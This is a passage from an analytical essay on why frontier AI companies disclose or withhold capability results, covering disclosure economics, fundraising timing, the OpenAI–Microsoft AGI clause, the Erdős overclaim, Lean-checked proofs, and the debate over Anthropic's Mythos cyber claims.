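Suijs then assumes that preparing the evidence costs money. In that case, if the rival would pursue even a company that disclosed nothing, a company with poor results may pay to prove that they are poor, so that the rival leaves it alone. An AI company might do this by letting outside evaluators publish its mediocre scores. A leading company could not do the same, because its true scores would reveal its lead.

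In a 1990 model that Smith also summarises, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton considered a firm that fears a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter the market whatever the firm discloses, the firm has little to protect and tells investors everything. The firm keeps quiet when its news could change the competitor's decision, which happens when entry is expensive or the competitor starts out pessimistic. By the same reasoning, an AI company whose rivals are already buying every chip they can get would protect little by staying silent.

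A company's disclosures can give rivals knowledge they can use, as well as showing them how well the company is doing. *Innovation and Communication* (Bhattacharya and Ritter, 1983) studies research companies that can convince outsiders of their worth only by revealing something competitors can use. Such a company, which in the paper's 1980 version is selling new shares to pay for an investment, discloses part of what it knows and keeps the rest secret. The disclosure can be convincing because a company with little knowledge to spare would lose too much by sharing it. An AI company might publish one training technique to show investors the quality of its research while keeping its better ones secret.

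A company may be least willing to reveal its most valuable discoveries to impress investors. Anton and Yao (2004) examine why firms tend to rely more on secrecy for more significant inventions when intellectual property protection is weak and disclosure helps imitators.

Whether a better-placed company speaks more or less than others depends on what it gains by speaking. In Ding's model of safety warnings, advanced laboratories speak less. Ding reports that Heinle and colleagues (2025) find the reverse for earnings forecasts, both in theory and in data. Short-term earnings and long-term prospects tend to go together, so rivals can learn about a firm's prospects from its short-term forecast and invest in response. Even so, firms with better long-term prospects have more reason to publish forecasts than weaker firms do.

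An AI company with a large lead may be keen to forecast its revenue but reluctant to report a dangerous capability, even if either would reveal its progress to rivals. This is probably because the rewards differ. Investors pay more for a company with better prospects, whereas the benefit of a safety warning depends on the danger it describes.

The way a company raises money can reveal information even if the company announces nothing. *Simultaneous Signalling to the Capital and Product Markets* (Gertner, Gibbons and Scharfstein, 1988) studies a company whose rival can see its financing contract. It finds that reasonable outcomes maximize the company's expected profit before paying investors, averaged over all the news the company might have had. Companies with good and bad news therefore often raise money on the same terms, so neither investors nor rivals can tell them apart.

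Suppose a company is equally likely to be ahead or behind. If its contract revealed that it was ahead, rivals would pursue it, costing it $50 billion. If the contract revealed that it was behind, rivals would relax, and it would gain $10 billion. Revealing the truth would therefore cost it $20 billion on average. If it offers the same terms in both cases, investors pay too little when it is ahead and too much when it is behind, but these errors cancel out on average, so offering the same terms is better. If rivals gave up when they saw that the company was ahead, revealing the truth could be better on average, and the company would then offer different terms when it was ahead.

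### What hiding costs the owners

An average doesn't help a leader that has to sell its shares too cheaply. Suppose a company is worth $500 billion, but investors will value it at $400 billion if it hides a result, with both figures including the new money. If it raises $10 billion while hiding the result, it has to give new investors 2.5 percent of the company instead of 2 percent. The extra half a percent is worth $2.5 billion, which the existing owners lose.

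Now suppose that pursuit would cost the company $50 billion. Five percent of that is $2.5 billion, so hiding pays only if disclosure would raise the chance of pursuit by more than 5 percentage points. In general, the threshold is

R × (V / P − 1) / L

where R is the money raised, V the company's true value, P the value investors give it if it hides the result, and L the loss from pursuit.

| Money raised | Share sold if it discloses | Share sold if it hides | Cost of hiding | Hiding pays if disclosure raises the chance of pursuit by more than |
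|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | $0 | 0 points |
| $10 billion | 2% | 2.5% | $2.5 billion | 5 points |
| $60 billion | 12% | 15% | $15 billion | 30 points |
| $110 billion | 22% | 27.5% | $27.5 billion | 55 points |

The last row uses the amount OpenAI announced in February, but the other figures are invented. With these numbers, a company that had to raise $200 billion would never gain by hiding, even if disclosure made rivals certain to pursue it.

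Understatement costs more than silence if investors believe it. If the company talked its value down to $350 billion while raising $60 billion, its owners would lose about $26 billion, compared with $15 billion under silence, and the threshold would rise from 30 points to 51. Playing down the result might calm rivals more than silence would, but the owners would lose more each time the company sold shares.

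Understatement therefore does more harm to a company that needs outside capital than to one that lives on its own profits. Google, Meta and Microsoft are close to the first row of the table. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have recently been much further down.

Even profitable companies have some reason to impress investors, because a low share price makes it more expensive to pay staff in shares. Their managers may also have personal reasons to care about the price. *The Impact of Financial Disclosure on Firm Innovation*, by Lucas Mahieux on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, models two firms that can learn from each other's experiments with a new production method. When managers care about short-term share prices and disclosure is voluntary, they always report good news and withhold bad news. Rivals then learn as much from the good news as they would if disclosure were compulsory. A chief executive who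 wants a higher share price this quarter might therefore reveal a lead that the company could hide without running short of money.

Timing also matters, because existing owners lose money only when the company sells shares below their true value. A company could announce its best results before a funding round and go quiet afterwards. Anthropic, which recently went public, may have less need to impress investors for a while. A company that expects to need more money soon has less freedom to stay quiet, because a result it hides in spring may be old news by the time it sells shares in autumn.

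### Telling investors in private

A company could impress investors without alerting rivals if it could show its result to investors alone, in private briefings under confidentiality agreements. It could also hold a closed demonstration to show what a model can do without revealing how the company built it. But a rival may still speed up its own work after learning only that the result is possible.

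The people at an investor meeting are an obvious source of leaks, even when none of them works for a rival. Some investors back several AI companies, and others have to consult partners, lawyers and banks before they commit tens of billions of dollars. A confidentiality agreement lets the company sue a leaker it can identify, but only after its rivals have heard the news. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) argue that some managers who expect a leak will disclose the information first.

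Even an investor who says nothing can reveal a promising result by paying a high price. If outsiders expected a valuation of $400 billion and investors who have seen the result invest at $500 billion, a rival that learns the price can guess that they saw something good. Prices are hard to keep secret. Reuters reported the size and valuation of OpenAI's latest fundraising, citing a single source. A company could postpone the problem by selling notes that convert into shares at a price set later, when its lead is either safe or public. The contract would then contain no valuation for a rival to interpret.

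Private briefings also create difficulties between investors, particularly in an IPO. *Voluntary Disclosure and Informed Trading* considers how companies weigh openness against strategic silence in an IPO. Investors without inside knowledge worry that they will get many shares in bad offerings and few in good ones, because better-informed buyers take the good ones. Public disclosure reduces that worry and helps attract buyers, but silence can sometimes secure a higher expected price. If an AI company had briefed only its favourite funds, other investors would have reason to demand a discount.

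A company can submit a confidential draft of its registration document, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. This hides its accounts from rivals for some months, but it also hides them from investors, so it delays disclosure without helping to impress them. The company must publish the document before it starts marketing its shares, and once it is listed, securities law limits what it can tell selected investors before it tells the public.

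Listed companies can still withhold some information. Smith cites research showing that companies often black out parts of contracts they must file with the SEC. Smith also cites Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021), who found that managers sometimes refuse to answer analysts' questions about amounts of money, places and times, and who attribute this to a wish to protect proprietary information. An AI company could use both methods to conceal how many chips it has ordered and when they will arrive. But analysts would notice a refusal to answer, as would any rival listening to the call.

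### What drug companies and inventors do

Evidence from the drug industry suggests that competition changes what companies disclose. *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) studies whether drug companies report the results of their clinical trials. It uses difference-in-differences, comparing the change in reporting at companies that saw a competitor's drug approved with the change over the same period at companies that did not. Approval of a competitor's drug made a company 13 percent less likely to report its results.

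Kao concludes that companies may withhold results to protect or improve their competitive position, though it is less clear whom they are hiding the results from. A company whose drug looks worse than the newly approved one has reason to hide that from doctors and investors, even if no rival would react. This is good evidence that companies stay silent for strategic reasons, but weaker evidence that leading companies hide their strengths.

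Smith points out that a successful trial can give a drug or biotechnology company secure monopoly power, so the company loses little by telling competitors about the result. A biotechnology company selling shares can therefore show its best trial results to investors and rivals. If it says nothing, investors have good reason to suspect that the results were bad or have not arrived. AI companies mostly lack this advantage because patents protect a new molecule much better than they protect a method of training AI, so an AI company's silence is harder to interpret.

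Companies that are behind sometimes publish to hurt the leaders. The America Invents Act of 2011 put slow filers at a disadvantage by changing US patent law to favour the first inventor to file over the first to invent. *Strategic Scientific Disclosure* (Valentine, Zhang and Zheng, 2025) finds that companies responded by publishing more scientific papers in the fields where they were slow, apparently because a published idea is no longer new and a competitor cannot patent it. The effect was stronger where competition was more intense and where inventors changed employers more often, which helped companies judge their relative position. Patent examiners also rejected more of the competitors' applications as unoriginal or obvious, which suggests that the tactic worked.

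An AI company that cannot catch up with a rival's secret method might gain by publishing its own, so that nobody can charge for something similar. An investor who treats open publication as a sign of strength could therefore be backing the company that is behind.

Patent announcements test more directly whether companies consider their rivals' reactions. The US patent office normally keeps an application secret for 18 months, but a company can announce in a press release that it has applied, without explaining the invention. *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) models how a rival responds to such an announcement. A rival whose research is not very similar learns mainly that it may have to pay for a licence, and may stop investing, while one whose research is very similar learns that its own project will probably succeed, and may start. The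 model therefore predicts fewer announcements where companies' research is more alike.

To test this, Angenendt and Ganglmair searched US press releases from 2015 to 2021 and found 1,797 that announced patent applications. They used the product descriptions in companies' annual reports to estimate how similar the companies in each industry were. Industries with more similar companies were less likely to have any announcements. Across the 285 industries in their regression, an increase of 0.1 in the similarity index was associated with about 47 percent lower odds of any announcement.

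The type of competition mattered too. In some industries, a company cuts back when its competitor expands, so announcing a better technology can make the competitor retreat. In others, a company answers an aggressive move with one of its own, such as a matching price cut. In 35 percent of industries of the first kind, at least one company announced a patent application, compared with 30 percent of the second. The gap is small, and similarity of products is only a rough measure of similarity in research. The comparison is also between whole industries, which differ in many other ways.

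Frontier AI companies do very similar research on similar chips, so by this reasoning they should be unusually quiet about breakthroughs. Their need for money may explain why they often are not. Angenendt and Ganglmair found that when an industry's share of firms with fewer than five employees was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of an announcement were about 22 percent higher. They connect this with Mohammadi and Khashabi's (2021) finding that start-ups became more likely to receive venture capital when the law made their patent applications public. OpenAI and Anthropic are far larger, but they have also depended on outside investors.

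## What do capability claims win, and how often have they been exaggerated?

In February 2026 investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, when it expected $14 billion of sales over the following year, according to O'Brien's *Anthropic’s $380 billion valuation vaults it next to OpenAI, SpaceX* (2026). Investors who pay 27 times a year's sales are buying a company's future, so their beliefs about models that do not exist yet matter a great deal. Researchers, officials and business partners also act on such beliefs, though they do not all reward the same claims.

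### Investors and the calendar

By early June Anthropic's valuation had reached $965 billion. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* attributes the company's leading position largely to its early focus on business customers. Sales may therefore have contributed more to the valuation than the company's claims about its technology.

Still, the timing of the claims looks suspicious at first. These are eight prominent claims and results from OpenAI and Anthropic, some of them real achievements, each listed with what the company was negotiating at the time.

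| Date | Claim or result | The company's dealings around then |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An OpenAI executive claims that GPT-5 has solved ten open mathematical problems | New agreement with Microsoft the same month |
| 20 February 2026 | OpenAI publishes its attempts at ten research-level problems | $110 billion of investment announced the same month |
| 7 May | Anthropic reports "early signs" of AI building itself | Draft S-1 submitted 25 days later |
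| May | An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | Draft S-1 disclosed on 8 June |
| 4 June | Anthropic reports that Claude writes most of its code | Draft S-1 submitted three days earlier |
| About 1 August | OpenAI publishes ten mathematical results | Draft S-1 disclosed about eight weeks earlier |
| September | An OpenAI model solves the Navier–Stokes problem | Seeking at least $30 billion by late September |
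| 6 October | OpenAI publishes 722 mathematical manuscripts | The same fundraising still under way |

Only the August results were published well away from a deal. But claims can fall near deals by chance. Suppose a company has four such events a year, evenly spaced, and a sceptic counts any claim within 30 days of one as suspicious. Those periods cover 244 days, so about two thirds of the company's claims would look suspicious even if it had chosen the dates at random. A good new model also gives a company something to announce and investors a reason to buy at the same time. Anthropic's June paper used data from May, so it could hardly have come out much before the filing.

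If claims made near a funding round turned out false more often than other claims, that would be better evidence of strategic timing. Eight cases are far too few to detect such a pattern.

A popular topic may attract investment even when a single claim does not. Anthropic's June paper popularized "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that builds its own successors. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes a comment by the analyst Michael Spencer that the latest huge seed rounds (a start-up's first investments) had gone to companies working on it. However, those investments may have come before the topic became popular.

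### Researchers, who like to publish

On 2 January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's founding, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman about how open the organisation should be. The email is reproduced on Internal Tech Emails, a site that publishes company correspondence. Sutskever worried that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science", though sharing everything was "the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes".

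Musk replied "Yup". When OpenAI later published the exchange in its dispute with Musk, it ended the quotation in its main text just before the words about recruitment. Anyone who read only the main text would not have learned that one of the founders valued openness partly as a way to hire people and expected it to become less useful over time. But the email is one person's opinion from OpenAI's first weeks, and it does not prove that the company followed such a plan.

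Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, compared the job offers that individual scientists had received and found that offers with more freedom to publish tended to pay less. This suggests that scientists accept lower pay because they enjoy publishing. Letting them publish could also raise their pay, since it may give the firm earlier access to useful discoveries and the firm may share the extra earnings with them, but this effect seems to be weaker.

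Some of the 1,400 junior life scientists surveyed in *The Price of Silence* would have given up publishing for nothing. Those who saw publications mainly as a way to get their next job asked for less compensation to give it up than those who wanted to advance knowledge. More able and better-trained scientists asked for more, which is a problem for secretive employers that want to hire them. In line with this, Ahmad (2022) argues in *The Big Reveal* that companies publish more of their AI research when scientists are scarce and can bargain harder.

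Yet many AI companies now publish little research, even though they pay their researchers well. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) finds that the top 1 percent of publishing scientists in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap that has grown fivefold since 2001. Researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. More than half of private AI companies worth over $1 billion have never led a scientific paper, according to a July 2026 analysis quoted on the blog Roughly Daily.

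If 1,000 researchers each demanded an extra $1 million a year for staying silent, it would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1 percent of the investment OpenAI announced in February. A company can afford that as long as investors believe in it, so impressing investors also helps it recruit. The company can also show recruits its results, such as a proof of a famous conjecture, instead of its methods.

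### Officials, who can buy or restrict

In July 2025 the US Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Being among the leaders was enough to get that ceiling, and being first did not raise it.

A reputation for powerful AI also attracts controls. Axios reported the day after Anthropic filed its draft S-1 that President Trump was considering an order that could make companies share new models with regulators before release. Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies, and Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted a tax on data centres. Looking capable also had not guaranteed Anthropic good relations with the Pentagon, a customer with which it had an unresolved dispute.

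Half of Anthropic was worth more than $480 billion at the time, over 2,000 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Sanders' proposal was unlikely to become law, but even a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half the company would have meant an expected loss larger than the entire contract. Given these figures, a company concerned only with Washington would try to look useful and unremarkable.

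Companies often tell officials the opposite, which critics attribute to a wish to shape regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture agenda", meaning that it talks about safety to get rules that slow its rivals. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic rejects this. A simpler explanation is that officials, investors and recruits all read the same announcements, and a company that needs $30 billion will not write them mainly for senators. Warnings that a model is dangerous raise more doubt about a company's motives than claims that it is capable.

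### The contract that depended on a claim

For years OpenAI could have changed its legal position by claiming that it had built AGI, because under its partnership with Microsoft that achievement would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement through the companies' own statements. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. Its charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is far too loose for a contract worth billions. The arrangement gave OpenAI a reason to judge that it had met this definition and Microsoft a reason to disagree.

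A 2023 agreement, whose terms the news site The Information reported in December 2024, used a financial test instead. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An impressive demonstration would no longer have been enough, but because the systems only had to be "able to generate" the profits, there was still room to argue about what they would earn in the future.

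In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would have needed evidence for a declaration it could previously have made with almost none. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or after 2030, whichever came first.

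A lot of money soon depended on the clause. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), OpenAI planned to use Amazon's chips in return for Amazon's $50 billion, and Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal. OpenAI therefore had a strong reason to escape Microsoft's exclusive rights, but it did not declare AGI. In February both companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, and in April they renegotiated.

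Microsoft (2026) announced the current terms on 27 April. It keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may sell through any cloud provider. Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of its revenue, but OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its own through 2030, at the same percentage up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and The Decoder, an AI news site, both conclude that the AGI clause is gone. That seems right, since the licence and the payments now run to fixed dates.

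OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter to the end of September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total and more than it made from Xbox, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). If OpenAI announced that it had built AGI, the published terms of the companies' partnership would not change, so OpenAI now has one less reason to exaggerate what its models can do, and Microsoft has one less reason to play them down.

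### Ten problems that were already solved

The clearest exaggeration by a frontier company in this period concerned the Erdős problems, a large set posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on another eleven. An OpenAI vice president, Kevin Weil, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts.

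Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", Fortune (2025) reported. On Bloom's site, "open" means only that Bloom does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that Bloom had missed, which is useful, but Weil had announced it as original mathematics. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing". According to The Decoder, most of the posts disappeared and the researchers admitted their mistake.

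Sellke's phrase "listed as open" was accurate. Weil, who was further from the work, changed the wording slightly to "previously unsolved", which made the claim false. This looks more like carelessness than a plan, because anyone who wanted to deceive investors would be unlikely to choose a claim that the owner of a public website could refute in one post.

OpenAI was more careful in February 2026, when it tried First Proof, a set of ten unpublished problems that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own research. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review". Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, still overclaimed at first, saying that an unreleased model had solved six problems, but he then reduced this himself to a likely five, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*.

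Then in May an unreleased OpenAI model did what Weil had claimed, disproving a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to a news report from that month, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the result impressed Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who had once tried and failed to disprove the conjecture.

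Other mathematicians soon used the result. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers inspired by the result, including one by Bloom and three colleagues that disproves another well-known conjecture. Such use is stronger evidence than praise that the result is right, because researchers who build on a proof have good reason to check it.

### How a proof checker replaces trust

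Expert review is slow and few people are qualified to do it, so OpenAI supplied proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, for the ten results it published around 1 August. Someone writes the theorem and a step-by-step proof in Lean's formal language. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Lean rejects the proof if any step does not follow.

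Anyone can download such a file and run the check without trusting OpenAI or understanding the argument. Unlike a worker such as Sally, who can claim an ability she lacks, a company cannot produce a file that passes unless it has a proof. Others can therefore verify the company's claim to have solved the problem, even though it keeps its training methods secret.

Lean's check covers less than people may assume. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone mistakenly defined the prime numbers to include 1, Lean would accept a proof about the wrong set of numbers. Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. It would have accepted correct formal versions of all ten solutions in the Erdős episode, because only Weil's account of the mathematics was wrong.

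A proof also doesn't show how often the model fails. OpenAI estimated that finding the August solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its public prices. Willison (2026), who took this as the price of each problem, pointed out that OpenAI had not revealed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution. The model's success rate would be 50 percent if OpenAI had tried twenty problems to get its ten proofs, but 1 percent if it had tried a thousand.

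Some mathematicians objected to the papers on other grounds. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints that OpenAI had broken academic norms, which matter here because a company can claim too much credit for a correct proof. OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and met the standards expected of human mathematicians, and it promised small updates.

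On 6 October OpenAI published far more, 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, again from a model it had not released. This time Willison's question had an answer, since the model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them. The Xena Project reported in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

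A day later OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI revised another 14, repairing proofs, correcting statements and clarifying assumptions, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. In total, OpenAI withdrew 0.4 percent of the manuscripts and withdrew or revised 2.4 percent. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on a wrong sign, so this kind of error should become rarer as companies formalise more of what they publish.

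Calling the three papers hype would be harsh. OpenAI had published the full arguments, which allowed people to find the mistake, and it explained the flaw in each paper it withdrew. The papers contained an honest error in new work, unlike Weil's post, which made a false claim about other people's work.

The size of the release drew a different complaint. A group of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI said nobody had asked for 700 papers at once, called the release a show of power, and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, reposted the statement. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians who advise OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion". The critics may well be right that the release was not intended only for mathematicians. But if investors and rivals saw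 a show of power, OpenAI did at least have the capability it was showing.

Unravelling, in which investors come to read silence as bad news, requires a way to prove good news. Lean, a proof checker, provides one for mathematics. Once one company uses it to prove what its model can do, its competitors' silence is harder to explain. An investor can now ask any frontier company for its checked proofs and treat having none as a bad sign.

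### What Anthropic reported about itself

Nobody has counted how often AI companies exaggerate, and the known corrections are a poor guide because outsiders can check only some claims. Bloom could refute Weil because Weil's claim was about specific problems that anyone could look up, but outsiders have no public record to check if a company overstates how much faster its own engineers work.

Anthropic made such claims on 4 June 2026 in *When AI builds itself*, which reported that Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase in May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding tool, Claude Code. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic concluded that AI able to design its own successor did not exist yet but "could come sooner than most institutions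 are prepared for".

Anthropic itself called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It had also asked 130 research employees to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to their output without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, and Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

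In one test, Anthropic asked Claude what to do next at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down a wrong path. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Claude's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote that the models won only about 20 percent of the time on 127 other moments, when the researcher had already chosen well. Readers who saw only the first figure would get a very flattering picture of Claude's judgement.

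Even a true eightfold gain in coding would not make AI research eight times faster. If coding took up half the work and everything else stayed the same, research would go about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic made the same general point and added that human review of the new code had already become a bottleneck.

Anthropic put the eightfold figure in its introduction and the caveat much further down. Nolan repeated the 80 percent figure and the eightfold increase without the caveat. The Erdős claim also reached a wider audience without its qualification, though in that case an OpenAI executive had left it out.

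Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who wrote the paper with Marina Favaro, described the motive as candour. Clark told Axios in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) that it was best to "give people a sense of what's coming", and that the company wanted lawmakers to know about the subject early. Clark had already put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60 percent in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published on 7 May. The June paper also supported a verified slowdown of AI development, which is an odd position to present to prospective shareholders who expect growth.

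Nolan noted that the paper came just after the filing, and that some observers wondered whether Anthropic wanted to stir up excitement before its IPO. Anthropic also risked little by supporting a slowdown, because its support applied only if several well-funded laboratories in more than one country stopped too. In February it had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate.

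The caveats are some evidence of candour, though a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to include them anyway. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in the paper, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. That is probably the best description, since a sincere prediction that AI will soon improve itself appeals to investors as it stands.

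Anthropic may also have revealed less than it seemed to. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had claimed in April that AI wrote a similar share of OpenAI's code, so Anthropic's 80 percent figure did not show rivals that they were behind. OpenAI responded publicly by writing that it, too, saw "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

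## Is "too dangerous to release" a warning or an advertisement?

A company that calls its model dangerous is also calling it powerful. If a model can help a novice break into a bank's computers, it can also help the bank's engineers find the vulnerabilities first, and investors can see that. When the company withholds the model for safety reasons, it also prevents outsiders from checking the warning. Critics have suspected AI companies of using alarm as marketing since at least 2019.

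### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several coherent paragraphs, most famously a news story about unicorns that spoke English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", and would release a much smaller one instead. One fear was that people would use GPT-2 to produce cheap, convincing disinformation.

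Critics accused OpenAI of hype within weeks. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discusses the accusations, but its author, a former OpenAI intern, had been "pretty shocked" by how good GPT-2's unicorn story was. In late 2016 he or she had looked through a dialogue model's output for a single plausible sentence. EFF, a digital rights group, left open whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

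OpenAI then released GPT-2 in stages. According to MIT Technology Review, the first version was 8 percent of the full size and the second about a quarter. A third, about half the full size, followed in August. That month Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, doubted that the model had deserved the fanfare. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by then OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the released versions and knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. OpenAI released the complete model in November, and its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

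GPT-2 was as fluent as OpenAI had said, but the harm did not appear that year. OpenAI's caution can't explain much of that, since five other groups had the full model by August. Researchers outside OpenAI evidently took the worry seriously too, because some of these groups also released their models in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that a team from the University of Washington and Etzioni's own institute held back the larger versions of a similar model called GROVER.

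### What Anthropic said about Mythos

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said on 7 April that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Its evidence was that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

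Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which the price would be $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). This gave Google and Microsoft, which train competing models, access to Anthropic's best one.

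Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of many unrepaired flaws. A hash is a short string of characters that a fixed procedure calculates from a document. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the document existed in April. This let Anthropic commit to a claim without helping attackers. Outsiders would still have to wait for the repairs to judge how serious the flaws were, and a hash cannot show how much help the model had.

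### "Fear-based marketing"

Sam Altman accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" on the Core Memory podcast, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman competes with Anthropic for customers and investors, so he also has a commercial interest in what he says. OpenAI had run its own restricted programme for cybersecurity users since February, and Ding notes that it expanded the programme shortly after Anthropic's announcement.

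In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped". The critic accepted some of the results, but complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and did not know what part humans had played in finding the flaws.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, defended the restrictions without calling the model a miracle. He thought it was about as good as one should expect from a larger model after the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold at which its hacking ability became frightening. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose own video about Mythos had drawn complaints of alarmism, was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities, as he wrote in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

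*What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) reports two further views. Richard Whaling, a researcher at a security start-up, shared Anthropic's concerns but suspected that the company also lacked the chips to offer such a large model to everyone. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of AI at Syracuse University, said that Anthropic's approach "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world".

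Shakarian's point doesn't depend on Anthropic being insincere. A bank's head of security who fixes a serious flaw because of Anthropic's warning has good reason to buy from Anthropic later. A sincere warning may even be a better advertisement than an insincere one, because people who test it are more likely to find it true.

### How dangerous the model was

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the model soon after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on separate hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn pointed out that the institute could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

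In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It distinguished between finding a flaw and exploiting it by turning it into a working attack. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, mostly of exploiting flaws, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5.

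Part of the dispute came from confusing two versions of Mythos Preview. Some published tests used the earlier version, which was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5. People who saw little difference between the companies' models were right about that version, but Anthropic had given its partners the later, much stronger one.

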